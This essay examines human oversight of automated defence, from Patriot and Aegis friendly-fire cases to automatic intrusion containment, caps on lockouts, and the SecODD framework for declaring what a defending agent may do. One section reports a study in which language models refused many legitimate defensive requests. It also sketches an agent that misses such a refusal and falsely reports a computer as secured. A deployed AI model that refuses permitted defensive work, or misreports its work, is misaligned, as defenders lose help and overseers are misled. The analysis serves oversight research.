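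In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) looked more closely at the crews. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence systems, argued that the Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question, and had trained them largely through routine drills. Crews trained this way rarely learn when the system is likely to be wrong. If an operator lacks the expertise to disagree with an automated system, the system is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

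An extra approval step would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew did decide to fire, in line with their training. This complicates the Defense Science Board's recommendation of more operator control. The panel also wanted better displays and links to other sensors, which would have given the crew a reason to hesitate.

### When the person makes the mistake

Automation was not the main cause in the best-documented recent case. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. The jet's crew ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 but missed.

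The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that the team in the ship's combat centre had failed to correct the captain's poor grasp of the situation. It also found a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group. Besides these human errors, it found faults in the systems that identify friendly aircraft and share tracks between ships. The captain, not an automatic system, ordered the engagement, but these faults made the wrong order easier to give.

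An older case is stronger evidence against the view that human judgment is safer. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew had better data than the Patriot's operators and far more time, since the airliner had taken off about seven minutes before the missiles hit it.

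### Whether supervision in the last seconds is real

Supporters of automatic defence argue that nothing else can work against a large attack. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* sets out a proposal by the defence analysts Clark and Gunzinger to have autonomous systems engage most threats 10 to 40 nautical miles (about 19 to 74 km) away. The horizon calculation supports their argument about speed, but it also shows that a sea-skimming missile would be below the ship's horizon for most of that range. An aircraft or another ship would have to detect the missile first, so the defence would depend on the kind of data-sharing that failed in 2003 and 2024.

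Critics reply that a person with a few seconds and only the machine's data will approve whatever the machine recommends. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports a similar warning from a September hearing in Washington on AI that helps choose targets to attack. An attacker can often wait while someone checks a target, so the case for skipping the check is much weaker for an attacker than for a ship with a missile 20 seconds away.

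In missile defence, the critics are right about the Tornado, and asking a supervisor who approves everything only adds delay. But the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases are evidence against simply giving people more of the decision. An operator can contribute in the last seconds only with information the machine lacks, such as the route of a returning aircraft or the fact that the enemy has no missiles of the kind shown on the screen.

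Most of the useful human control therefore comes earlier. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. This is true of the displays and mostly true of the classification software, but commanders still choose the operating envelope, which sets what the weapon may defend, when, and which actions it may take on its own. They can use automatic mode when they expect many missiles and have few aircraft in the air, and require approval for each shot when they expect few missiles and have many aircraft in the air, as in Iraq.

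Choosing between automatic fire and human approval is hardest when a ship faces frequent missile attacks while its own side's jets are landing nearby, as in the Red Sea. Automatic fire endangers the pilots, but waiting for approval leaves the ship more exposed to missiles. Reliable identification of friendly aircraft would reduce both risks, whereas switching modes only reduces one by increasing the other.

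## How automatic containment of intrusions works

As with missile defences, people control automatic containment partly by deciding beforehand what the software may cut off. But an intrusion can last for days, so they often also have time to step in between automatic actions.

### Five days in one network

Microsoft (2026) describes a ransomware attack on an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that the intruder can demand payment to unlock them. The institution used Microsoft's Defender software, including its automatic attack disruption feature, which contains intruders. The intruder started from a computer that Defender did not monitor and already had a domain administrator's account, which gives control over almost every Windows computer in an organisation. Microsoft does not know how the intruder got the account.

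On the first day the intruder mapped the network and tried to guess passwords, and Defender raised alerts. On the second day the intruder stole the credentials of several more privileged accounts and began moving between computers. Defender then cut off five accounts, which blocked thousands of attempts to sign in or reach other machines.

The intruder still had other accounts, and on the fifth day used them to attack through Group Policy, the Windows mechanism that lets administrators change settings on many computers at once. The first malicious policy switched off parts of Defender. In response, Defender paused new policies on the devices within the intruder's reach, which protected about 85% of them from the first policy. About ten minutes later the intruder, unaware of the pause, added a second policy to make each computer copy and run the ransomware, but no computers were encrypted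 this way.

The intruder also sent ransomware directly to computers over the network's file-sharing protocol, and this did encrypt some of them before Defender cut off over a dozen more accounts and devices. Microsoft says Defender fully protected about 97% of the devices the intruder tried to encrypt. If those are the 700 devices Microsoft counts as saved, about 20 were encrypted.

The ten-minute margin was less narrow than it sounds, because Windows computers by default fetch new policies only every 90 to 120 minutes. An administrator who deleted the second policy within a quarter of an hour would probably have saved most of the computers too. The direct attack over file sharing left no time for such a delay.

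Staff also had about three days between the first containment and the final attack. Microsoft does not say how they used that time, but the intruder's remaining accounts still worked on the fifth day. Automatic containment had slowed the intruder but not removed them. Microsoft, which chose this case to promote its product, says the damage would otherwise have been far worse. That is plausible, since the ransomware policy was already in place.

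### From alerts to a decision

Many of the alerts in such an attack could have an innocent explanation, such as an administrator changing a group policy or an employee mistyping a password. Defender therefore combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident before it acts, according to Microsoft. It then identifies the devices and accounts the intruder controls and contains them.

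Microsoft gives exact times for a smaller attack, on the direct-selling company QNET. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the intruder's server.

| Time | Event | Seconds since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | The fetched code runs, and two detectors raise alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender has combined the alerts and chosen to isolate the computer | 102 |
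| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The computer is off the network | 128 |

As in the FAA's figures for pilots, most of the time went to understanding the danger and deciding what to do. The measured time starts at the first alert. According to the same timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the intruder had a foothold for at least a minute, and possibly almost an hour, before Defender detected it.

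Microsoft says it keeps its confidence level for containment at 99% or higher. This is the precision of its detectors on customers' real data. Microsoft first tests a new detector in audit mode, which doesn't let it contain anything, and then releases it gradually. To judge whether each detection was a real attack, Microsoft combines the output of machine learning models, evidence from its other products and classification led by human experts.

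An average precision of 99% can include some containments based on much weaker evidence. If 90% of containments were 99.9% likely to be right and the other 10% only 91% likely, the average would still be 99%. Precision may also be lower at a company whose administrators use unusual tools. Microsoft checks its own detections, partly with machine learning, so a wrong detection counts as a success if the check makes the same mistake.

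In November 2025 Microsoft said that Defender had disabled nearly half a million compromised accounts in recent months. If the 99% precision figure applies to each account, about 5,000 of them were disabled by mistake. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks Defender missed.

### Choosing what to cut off

Defender has several ways to contain an intruder, and each leaves something open.

| Action | What enforces it | What the intruder may still be able to do |
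|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other protected devices, which refuse its traffic | Reach the internet and unprotected devices |
| Isolate a device | The device itself | Run programs on it, or use stolen passwords elsewhere |
| Contain a user | Protected devices, which refuse the account | Use the account on other devices and in cloud services |
| Disable a user | The directory that holds the account | Use other stolen accounts |
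| End a user's sessions | The service the user is signed in to | Sign in again, unless the account is also blocked |

The first two rows differ in which devices enforce the block. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* points out that Defender could already contain a device automatically, but only by having the devices around it refuse to communicate with it. In May 2026 Microsoft announced a preview of automatic isolation, which the compromised device enforces on itself. At QNET the malicious code had not spread, but it was already running on one computer, so blocking the user's account would not have stopped it from contacting the intruder's server. Isolation cut that connection but kept the computer connected to Microsoft's security services.

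Defender can also block the network address of a computer it does not monitor, such as the one where the attack on the educational institution began.

Blocking accounts works poorly against an intruder who has many of them. In June 2025 an intruder broke into a public sector organisation through a flaw in a web server. Within 24 hours, according to Microsoft, the intruder had used a privileged account to copy the credentials of the organisation's whole directory. As Microsoft's Defender software blocked the abused accounts, the intruder kept switching to new ones. Weeks later the intruder tried common passwords on many accounts and got into at least 14 servers.

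Partway through this attack, Microsoft switched on a new feature called predictive shielding, which restricts accounts whose passwords an intruder has probably just stolen, before anyone misuses them. Defender could now block a top-level administrator's account in advance, and the intruder had to look for passwords elsewhere. The attack stopped on 28 July. Microsoft reasonably credits the containment, although the intruder may have given up for other reasons. Because the feature acts on probable theft alone, it responds faster but also restricts some accounts that the intruder would never have used.

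### Notice, time limits and release

When Defender contains something, it marks the incident with a yellow banner and an "Attack Disruption" tag, and can also email staff. The list of automatic actions may mislead analysts because it shows that Defender contained an account, for example, but not whether the account is still contained. Microsoft is previewing a status column that shows which restrictions are still active.

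Staff release devices and accounts from the incident page, and Microsoft advises them to finish investigating first. Microsoft also warns that some companies run scripts that regularly check that every current employee has a working account, and that such a script may accidentally re-enable an account Defender disabled during an attack.

Automatic isolation ends by itself after a set time, which Microsoft's overview does not specify. This limits the disruption if the isolation was a mistake and nobody notices. But if the attack was real and nobody has cleaned the computer by then, the intruder's program can connect again. Microsoft so far supports automatic isolation only on workstations, which makes sense under the threshold rule because isolating a server usually causes far more disruption.

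Customers can also exempt accounts, groups of devices and network addresses, though Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* recommends against this. Like an inhibit, an exemption prevents a wrong action against, for example, the account that runs a payment system, but it also leaves an intruder who steals that account free to use it. To opt out of attack disruption altogether, a customer has to open a support case and give a reason. This is slow compared with a system that acts in two minutes, so in an emergency staff have to rely on releasing contained assets one by one.

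### Asking a person first

Darktrace, a British company that sells a competing product, lets customers decide whether a person must approve each action. Its software learns each device's normal traffic and looks for departures from it. When it finds one, it can block particular connections, restrict the device to its normal traffic or cut it off completely. In human confirmation mode, the software proposes an action and waits for approval (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), while in autonomous mode it acts immediately.

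Customers can also set a schedule, such as requiring approval during office hours and letting the software act alone at night. Analysts can answer quickly during the day, when a wrong action would interrupt many people at work. A wrong action at night interrupts few people, and nobody may be there to approve a correct one. If a company requires approval around the clock but has nobody on duty at night, the software can only send alerts during those hours.

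For each group of devices, a Microsoft customer can select full automation, no automated response or one of three "semi" levels. According to Microsoft, attack disruption can contain devices without approval even at a "semi" level. The strictest of these levels requires approval for "all remediation actions", so an administrator who picks it could easily believe that Defender will wait for approval before containing a device. Only "no automated response" exempts the group, and it also switches off automated investigation.

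### How fast intruders move

AI has "compressed the security cycle from days to minutes", according to the annual Digital Defense Report by Microsoft (2026), which sells Defender. The speed of attacks in the company's own cases is more mixed. An intruder can be slow overall and still leave very little time to respond at the critical moment. The attack on the educational institution lasted five days, but its last two steps were ten minutes apart. In the public sector attack, the intruder took up to a day to get from a web server to the directory's credentials, and then stayed for weeks.

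Most published response times also come from vendors, and each vendor chooses the point from which it measures. Microsoft says that Defender disrupts ransomware in three minutes on average. *The Seven-Minute Ransomware Containment* describes a case from Ontinue, which sells round-the-clock monitoring by analysts with AI tools. The AI gathered the evidence and people isolated the server. The whole response took seven minutes from the first alert and finished before encryption began.

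Seven minutes would also have been enough time to respond between the two malicious policies at the educational institution. This suggests people can sometimes keep up if software has prepared the evidence and an analyst is ready to act on it. QNET, like many companies, has only a small security team. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO Online that automatic isolation matters most where such teams lack resources.

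### The objection that attacks were always automated

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the industry is selling an old problem as a new one. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he rejects vendors' claims that AI has brought attacks to "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

Hutchins points out that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. In 2003, infections by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and it reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Hutchins also argues that most criminals have little reason to build attacks with AI, because they can buy a finished service that works well. The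 supposed "first AI-powered ransomware" was a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. Hutchins concludes that companies should focus on preventing attacks, using familiar defences that don't need AI.

This is clearly right against a worm as fast as Slammer. In the 128 seconds that Defender took to isolate one computer at QNET, Slammer could have doubled 15 times, from one infected machine to more than 30,000. Microsoft had already published fixes for the flaws that Slammer and WannaCry used, and a company that had installed the fixes was safe from both worms however fast they spread.

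Prevention works less well against an intruder using an administrator's stolen password. Group Policy has no flaw to fix, and Microsoft argues that restricting it permanently would stop administrators from doing their work. Stricter rules on where administrators can sign in might have kept this intruder out, but a company cannot count on having closed every such gap. Even when a flaw can be fixed, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) says that organisations often need days or weeks to install the fix, while intruders can exploit the flaw within hours. It also reports that Microsoft's monthly release for October 2026 covered a record 1,413 flaws, and that AI is speeding up both the discovery of flaws and their use.

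In May, before Hutchins wrote his history, the consultant Robert Enderle defended automatic isolation in CSO Online, writing, "You have to bring an automated defense to an automated fight." Hutchins's history supports the need for automation, since nobody could have answered Slammer by hand, but it casts doubt on the idea that the automation has to use AI. A company that has left known flaws open should fix them before it pays for faster containment, but it will still need some containment for intruders who get in anyway.

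### Playbooks, detectors and agents

In these products, "AI" can mean a fixed playbook, a learned detector or a language-model agent. A fixed playbook is a written rule, such as "if this alert appears, isolate the device". It is predictable and easy to test, but it usually responds to one alert and does not use the rest of the evidence. A learned detector uses past examples to estimate whether a pattern of events is an attack. A language-model agent reads alerts and logs as text, decides what to look at next and may write its own commands. This makes it more flexible but harder to predict.

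Defender reaches its verdict using a mixture of decision trees, neural networks, models of how devices and accounts are connected, and small language models. It then runs a fixed procedure, the same one an analyst would start by hand. A wrong verdict can therefore isolate the wrong computer, but it cannot cause an unforeseen action.

Language-model agents in such products are mostly authorized to read and recommend. Microsoft sells two of these agents, which sort phishing reports and security alerts. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that in June Microsoft narrowed their email access from all messages to only those connected with an alert. At Ontinue, people isolate a server after the AI investigates.

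However, containment software is starting to choose which action to take, as well as whether to act. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft previewed vulnerability shielding, which protects computers with a known flaw until staff can install the fix. Its AI chooses the narrowest protection that will work and, during an attack, applies it without asking. The protections are temporary, and the feature is on by default.

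### A learned defender on a practice network

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026), researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm gave learned agents full control of the response to intrusions on a practice network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours to break into as many useful machines as it could. The defending agent checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

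The hand-written policy acted against everything that had an alert. The two learned agents were trained in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with 1% of alerts false and 1% missing. One version of the attacker took the shortest path to the payroll server, and the other explored. Some runs included simulated employees, whose ordinary work set off false alerts. The table gives the average combined cost of the intrusion and the defence, so lower is better.

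| Defender | Direct attacker | Direct, with employees | Exploring attacker | Exploring, with employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, practised with false alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| Learned, practised with perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Hand-written policy | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| No defence | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| People | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

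The agent that had practised with false alerts cost 29 to 39% less than the hand-written policy. The other learned agent did worse than that policy in every condition. Learning therefore helped only when the practice included the kinds of mistakes real detectors make.

The hand-written policy was also a weak baseline, because it cost more than doing nothing in all four conditions. Doing nothing even cost less than using the better learned agent against the direct attacker, who took over few valuable machines. With employees at work, the damage from that attack would have had to be more than three times as costly for the agent to be worth using. The agent saved money on average against the exploring attacker, but its results varied widely, and each average comes from only about seven or eight runs.

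False alerts were the main problem. Against the direct attacker, the better agent's penalty was about 80% higher when employees were present. At every check, each type of attack step then had a 3.3% chance of triggering a false alert, more than three times the rate in the agent's training. The defender couldn't undo either of its two commands, so a needless shutdown in the first few minutes reduced availability for the rest of the two hours. An agent that could also release machines might do considerably better.

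The five people in the test all had experience reading security logs. Against the exploring attacker, with employees at work, their defensive actions did about a fifth as much damage as the better agent's, and the intruder also did less harm than it did against the agent. Five people is a very small sample. The attack also took about two hours, so they had time to check an alert before acting, and the agent's faster response gave it little advantage. The result might be different in an attack with ten minutes between its decisive steps.

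### When the model refuses to help

Language models can also fail by refusing to help defenders, because AI companies train them to refuse requests that would help an attacker, and defenders often need to ask about the same things. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live systems against professional attackers in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all of them were legitimate.

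| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a computer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them. Claims of authorisation, such as being on the defending team, also made refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that made such claims, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claims, the refusal rate for the same requests fell to 13.7%. Perhaps attackers often claim to be authorised too, and the models have learned to distrust the claim.

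The 43.8% refusal rate for hardening requests counts vague answers that avoid the useful details as well as flat refusals. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave quite differently. The ranking of tasks is still concerning, because refusal rates were highest for work that defenders have to do during an attack.

A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the job by hand, but an unattended agent may not notice the refusal. Suppose an agent has to close a port that an intruder is using, and the language model it asks for the commands replies that it can't help. If the surrounding software checks only that a reply arrived, it moves on to the next step and eventually reports the computer as secured. The port is still open, and the report gives analysts a reason not to check it. Campbell and colleagues inferred this danger from their results but did not test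 it on a working agent.

Several steps in a row make it more likely. If an agent has to analyse the malware and then harden the computer, and the refusals are independent, the models in the study would help with both only about 37% of the time. (In practice a model that refuses one step may be more likely to refuse the next.)

The agent should therefore test the result instead of relying on the model's reply, for example by trying to connect to the port after closing it. If the connection succeeds, or the model refuses, the software can alert a person and meanwhile isolate the computer with a fixed playbook, which is cruder than an agent but runs even when the model refuses.

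## Wrong containment: causes, limits and reversal

Containment can fail by doing too little, as when an agent wrongly reports a port as closed, or by doing too much, as when software cuts off accounts and machines that no intruder has touched. Documented cases of excessive containment are scarce, probably because a company has little to gain from announcing that its security software locked out its own staff. A faulty software update, not a containment decision, caused the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which often comes up in discussions of this problem.

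### A false alarm about leaked passwords

Many companies use Microsoft's Entra ID service to check who is signing in to their software. On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs. A refresh token lets a user stay signed in without retyping a password, so anyone who copied one might get into the account. Microsoft cancelled the recorded tokens as a precaution, which should only have made the users sign in again.

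However, the cancellation also generated alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked, and Entra automatically locked the accounts, according to BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap*. The lockouts were an erroneous activation because the alerts were false, and they were much harsher than the mild precaution that triggered them.

Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reports first-hand how a component cancelled the writer's tokens at 05:01 UTC on a Saturday, about a minute after Microsoft had added the component to the writer's system. The writer could then no longer sign in to the chat program Teams, because Entra classed the account as at risk.

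Entra blocked only one account there, but other organisations fared worse. BleepingComputer quotes an administrator at an IT services firm who said about a third of its accounts had been locked out. A security provider said it had received over 20,000 notifications of leaked passwords overnight, from many customers. Both figures come from Reddit posts, and a notification does not always mean a lockout. Microsoft's statements do not give the number of affected accounts.

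There was good evidence that the alerts were false. Administrators said the accounts had unique passwords and showed no suspicious sign-ins. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that even people who sign in without a password lost access.

A user could easily restore one account by resetting the password, or an administrator could do so by marking the user as safe. Finding out what had happened took longer. The service health page that the Office 365 IT Pros writer checked showed no problem with Entra. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, Microsoft told one customer that the cause was a regional outage, although nobody had reported one. A Microsoft engineer told another administrator that there was no sign of a break-in, but that reclassifying the case would take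 an hour. Microsoft did not say how long the affected companies took to recover.

Petri sensibly advises administrators to check when Entra last updated each user's risk and to clear only the accounts that this incident affected, since someone's password may really have leaked that weekend. But Microsoft said it had sent the alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday, while the log at Office 365 IT Pros shows the problem on Saturday. An administrator who relied on Microsoft's times could have left Saturday's false alarms in place.

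### Nineteen minutes to undo, eight hours to recover

The most detailed public record of a recovery comes from a case that may not have been containment. On 19 May 2026, an automated action by Google Cloud wrongly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that runs other companies' software. Google has not publicly explained the suspension, so nobody outside Google knows whether a security system caused it. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway has 3 million users.

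The times below are in UTC and come from Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, Railway's own account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures and pages its engineers |
| 22:19 | The engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account |
| 22:35 | Services that Railway runs outside Google start to become unreachable |
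| 23:54 | All disks are ready again |
| 01:38 | The network works again |
| 04:00 | Customers can use Railway's dashboard and programming interface |
| 06:14 | Railway considers the services restored and keeps watching them |

Google reversed its decision 19 minutes after the first failures, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Disks, computers and network connections each needed separate repair. Then Railway had to release a backlog of jobs slowly to avoid overloading its systems, and the code-hosting site GitHub began limiting its connections because so many programs were retrying at once.

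The damage spread even after Google restored Railway's account. Railway also runs services on Amazon's cloud and on its own machines, and those never stopped. But the directory used to route internet traffic to them was on Google's cloud. Railway's other machines kept a temporary copy, which began to expire six minutes after the restoration. Customers could not fetch their backups either, because that required the dashboard or the programming interface.

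Estimating the cost of a wrong action from the time it takes to undo the command would therefore give a figure that is far too low. Eight hours is about 25 times as long as 19 minutes. If the cost rises in proportion, the *C* in the threshold rule is 25 instead of 1. With *D* at 50, the machine should then act alone only if the probability of a real danger exceeds 33%, rather than 2%.

### When an intruder provokes the lockout

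An intruder can also cause a lockout deliberately. Enriquez built a small test network with 18 accounts and simulated an intruder using several of them by hand. Once Microsoft's Defender had enough evidence of an attack, it disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, so nobody could get into the network's central directory.

The experiment shows a weakness that better detection would not fix. The simulated activity was hostile, so disabling an account that took part in it was correct by the usual measure. If all 18 accounts took part, Defender's precision was 100%, and the company would still have had no working accounts. CSO Online quotes Enriquez as saying that such systems do not consistently account for the effect on the whole organisation.

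A single test on a network of 18 accounts does not show how often this would work against a large company with more varied activity and staff on duty. An intruder also has to be active in the network already, and one who controls the domain administrator's account could disable every account directly. The technique is more worrying when an intruder has less access, because they could use it to lock out the people who would otherwise respond. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, which published the paper, warned that attackers can use badly configured automation to delay the response in this way.

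Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. The company advises customers to keep attack disruption on, because even a few more minutes of access can let an intruder do serious damage. It adds that customers can exempt particular accounts and reverse any automatic action.

Reversal offers less protection if the people entitled to reverse the action cannot sign in. Many companies link their internal directory to Entra so that staff have one account for both. According to Microsoft, when Defender disables such an account in the internal directory, it also disables the account in Entra. An administrator who depends on that account therefore loses access to both the cloud services and the internal network.

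It makes more sense to leave containment on and limit how much it can cut off before a person reviews it than to turn it off. At the educational institution that Microsoft described, the intruder had already prepared ransomware for the whole network. A day without working accounts would have been a much smaller loss than having files encrypted across that network.

### Limits on what the software may do

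The simplest limit is a cap on actions per hour. Suppose a company with 2,000 accounts lets its software disable at most 30 an hour. If a false alarm hit a third of the accounts, as the administrator on Reddit described, the software would need about 22 hours to disable all 667. Reaching the cap in the first hour would alert staff while 95% of those accounts still worked. The cap would have interfered little with Defender's response to the attack on the educational institution, where it cut off five accounts on one day and over a dozen accounts and devices on another.

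An intruder who knows about the cap may use it up by triggering lockouts on 30 unimportant accounts, then attack with another. So the software should keep responding after it reaches the cap. It can ask a person to approve further lockouts and meanwhile take milder steps, such as requiring an extra identity check at sign-in.

*SecODD*, the proposal for limiting autonomous cyber defence, uses a scenario to show the value of milder steps. Many people sign in with a six-digit code that changes about every half minute. After maintenance, a server's clock is wrong, so it rejects correct codes. The defending agent mistakes the burst of failures for an attack and cancels everyone's credentials, because nobody has capped how many it may cancel. The proposal would not let the agent do this, but would let it slow down repeated attempts or block a suspicious source.

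A cap of 30 would not have helped in Enriquez's network, which had only 18 accounts. A cap set as a share of all accounts would adapt better to small companies, though even one mistake is serious if it locks out the only administrator. Companies therefore also need emergency accounts that the software may never disable. Nobody uses these accounts for daily work, and staff keep their passwords offline. Exempting them creates a security gap, but a fairly safe one, because any sign-in to these idle accounts can raise an alarm with few false positives.

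Entra would probably not have locked out these users if it had required two independent indicators, a leaked password and a suspicious sign-in. The alerts were for leaked passwords, and administrators found no suspicious sign-ins. But waiting for both would give a thief with a stolen password at least one attempt before the software reacts, so it would be reasonable to ask for a new password on the first indicator and lock the account only on the second.

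Alarms from different programs are not necessarily independent. In the QNET attack, two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Microsoft calls them independent, but both were reacting to activity on the same computer, and an unusual but harmless script might have set off both. Requiring independent alarms also doesn't prevent a provoked lockout, because an intruder can take enough hostile actions to produce as many genuine indicators as the rule requires. Caps and emergency accounts still work in that case.

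Critical machines need stricter rules because of their higher *C*. Microsoft blocks the network addresses of compromised critical machines more narrowly, to stop an attack from spreading while letting ordinary work continue. Another option is to require two people's approval, which takes longer to get.

Automatic expiry helps most when nobody is at work. A computer wrongly isolated on Friday evening may stay cut off for 60 hours if staff return on Monday, but for only eight if the isolation expires after eight hours. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations that run essential services, recommends giving every automatic protection a review time and deciding beforehand which protections can expire by themselves and which should stay until someone confirms that the risk has passed. A block on a stolen password should stay, because the thief could use the password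 once the block expired.

Finally, staff have to practise undoing the action. The FBI suggests a test in which an automatic protection takes effect and notifies someone, and the person responsible for reversing it does so. Staff then repeat an everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill. Without this step, checking only whether the account was active again would have made Railway look healthy after 19 minutes. *SecODD* similarly measures recovery until the service is back in a safe state, and suspends the agent's authority to act if a rehearsal fails or takes too long.

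### Industrial plants

Isolating a computer is more dangerous when it controls machinery. If a water company's software isolates the computer that operators use to control a pump, the pump may keep following its last instruction while the operators can neither see the water level nor stop the pump. A false alarm can then lead to a flooded building, and reversing the isolation will not undo the damage.

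The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The guidance covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical systems such as dams, factories and traffic lights. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of this technology unless a person is involved, and to make sure every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

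The agencies are cautious for several reasons. AI systems may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. False alarms can stop production needlessly, and they distract operators, who may then make mistakes. Staff who rely on AI may also lose the skills to run the plant by hand, which weakens manual control as a fallback.

The guidance also places AI within a standard six-level model of a plant, which runs from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. It lists autonomous cyber defence at the top two levels, even when the defence protects equipment at lower levels. It encourages plants to send data out to AI systems without giving those systems permanent access to the plant's network. An AI defender with no access to that network cannot isolate a pump controller, but it can warn the operators or cut the connection between the office and the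 plant.

This arrangement leaves less protection against an intruder who has already reached the plant's own network. But it doesn't make every fast safety response wait for a person. Conventional safety systems can still act automatically on fixed rules, for example to shut down an overheating boiler. The guidance mainly concerns machine learning, language models and agents, which raise more complicated safety questions.

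Containment also has to be milder in a plant than in an office. For some industrial systems, the FBI considers a restricted mode safer than a full stop. The system keeps running, but only known users on approved networks can reach it, and nonessential functions are off. The FBI leaves the decision to take an essential service offline to the person with authority over it, who should write down the conditions for doing so in advance and name a deputy.

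### SecODD: declaring in advance what the agent may do

*SecODD* combines many of these limits in one framework. It borrows an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which are allowed to drive themselves only in declared conditions, such as on motorways in good weather. A company similarly declares the conditions in which its defending agent may act on its own.

The envelope covers four things: the assets the agent may act on (*A*), the times when it may act (*T*), the sensitivity of the data involved (*D*) and the actions it may take (*P*). In mathematical terms, the envelope is a set of permitted combinations,

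envelope ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*.

Permitting specific combinations is more flexible than keeping four separate lists. A company may want to let the agent isolate laptops at any hour but servers only at night. With separate lists, it would have to allow both kinds of machine and both times of day, which would also let the agent isolate a server at noon. With combinations, the company can leave out isolating servers during the day.

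In the framework's worked example, the agent may isolate a single test computer during normal supervised operation. It may not act alone on customer-facing services or during maintenance and migrations. A severe sign of ransomware, together with fresh proof that the systems reporting it are trustworthy, may temporarily allow the agent to isolate a machine that would otherwise be off limits.

The framework then defines four control states, which determine how much the agent may do without a person.

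| State | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action and wait for approval | A response plan waits for an analyst's signature |
| Reversible automated | Act alone if staff can undo the action within a set time | The agent isolates a computer that staff can reconnect within minutes |
| High-impact automated | Act alone with advance authorisation, followed by a mandatory review | The agent freezes the account under which an important program runs |
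| Halt | Almost nothing, since it is suspended | An operator stops an agent that is locking out staff by mistake |

Operators must have at least two independent ways to halt the agent, so that they can still stop it if an intruder or a fault blocks one of them.

### How likely is an override in time?

The most useful part of the framework is a number for human oversight. It is the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within a time limit *τ*, given the control state *s* and the time *t*:

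*P*(*s*, *t*) = Pr(qualified override within *τ* | *s*, *t*).

A company can use unannounced drills to estimate how often someone qualified responds in time. Suppose it holds 200 drills with a limit of 15 minutes, and someone qualified responds within the limit in 150 of them. The estimate is 150/200, or 75%. Its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/200), about 3 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 69% and 81%.

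This company would fail the framework's default test, which requires responses to arrive within the limit in 95% of drills, or 190 of the 200.

The probability of a timely response may also be well above the average by day and well below it at night. Suppose that staff responded in time in 108 of 120 drills held in office hours, but in only 42 of 80 held at night. The probability is then 90% by day and about 53% at night. If 70% of the agent's actions happen at night, a timely override is available for only 64% of all its actions. The company could pay for a night shift. It could also let the agent do less at night, but staff are less able to stop an intruder then too.

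Requiring two approvals lengthens the delay. If two people each have a 75% chance of responding in time, independently of each other, both will do so only 56% of the time. With four people on call, any two of whom may approve, the chance rises to 95%. In practice it would be lower, because the paging system could fail for all four at once.

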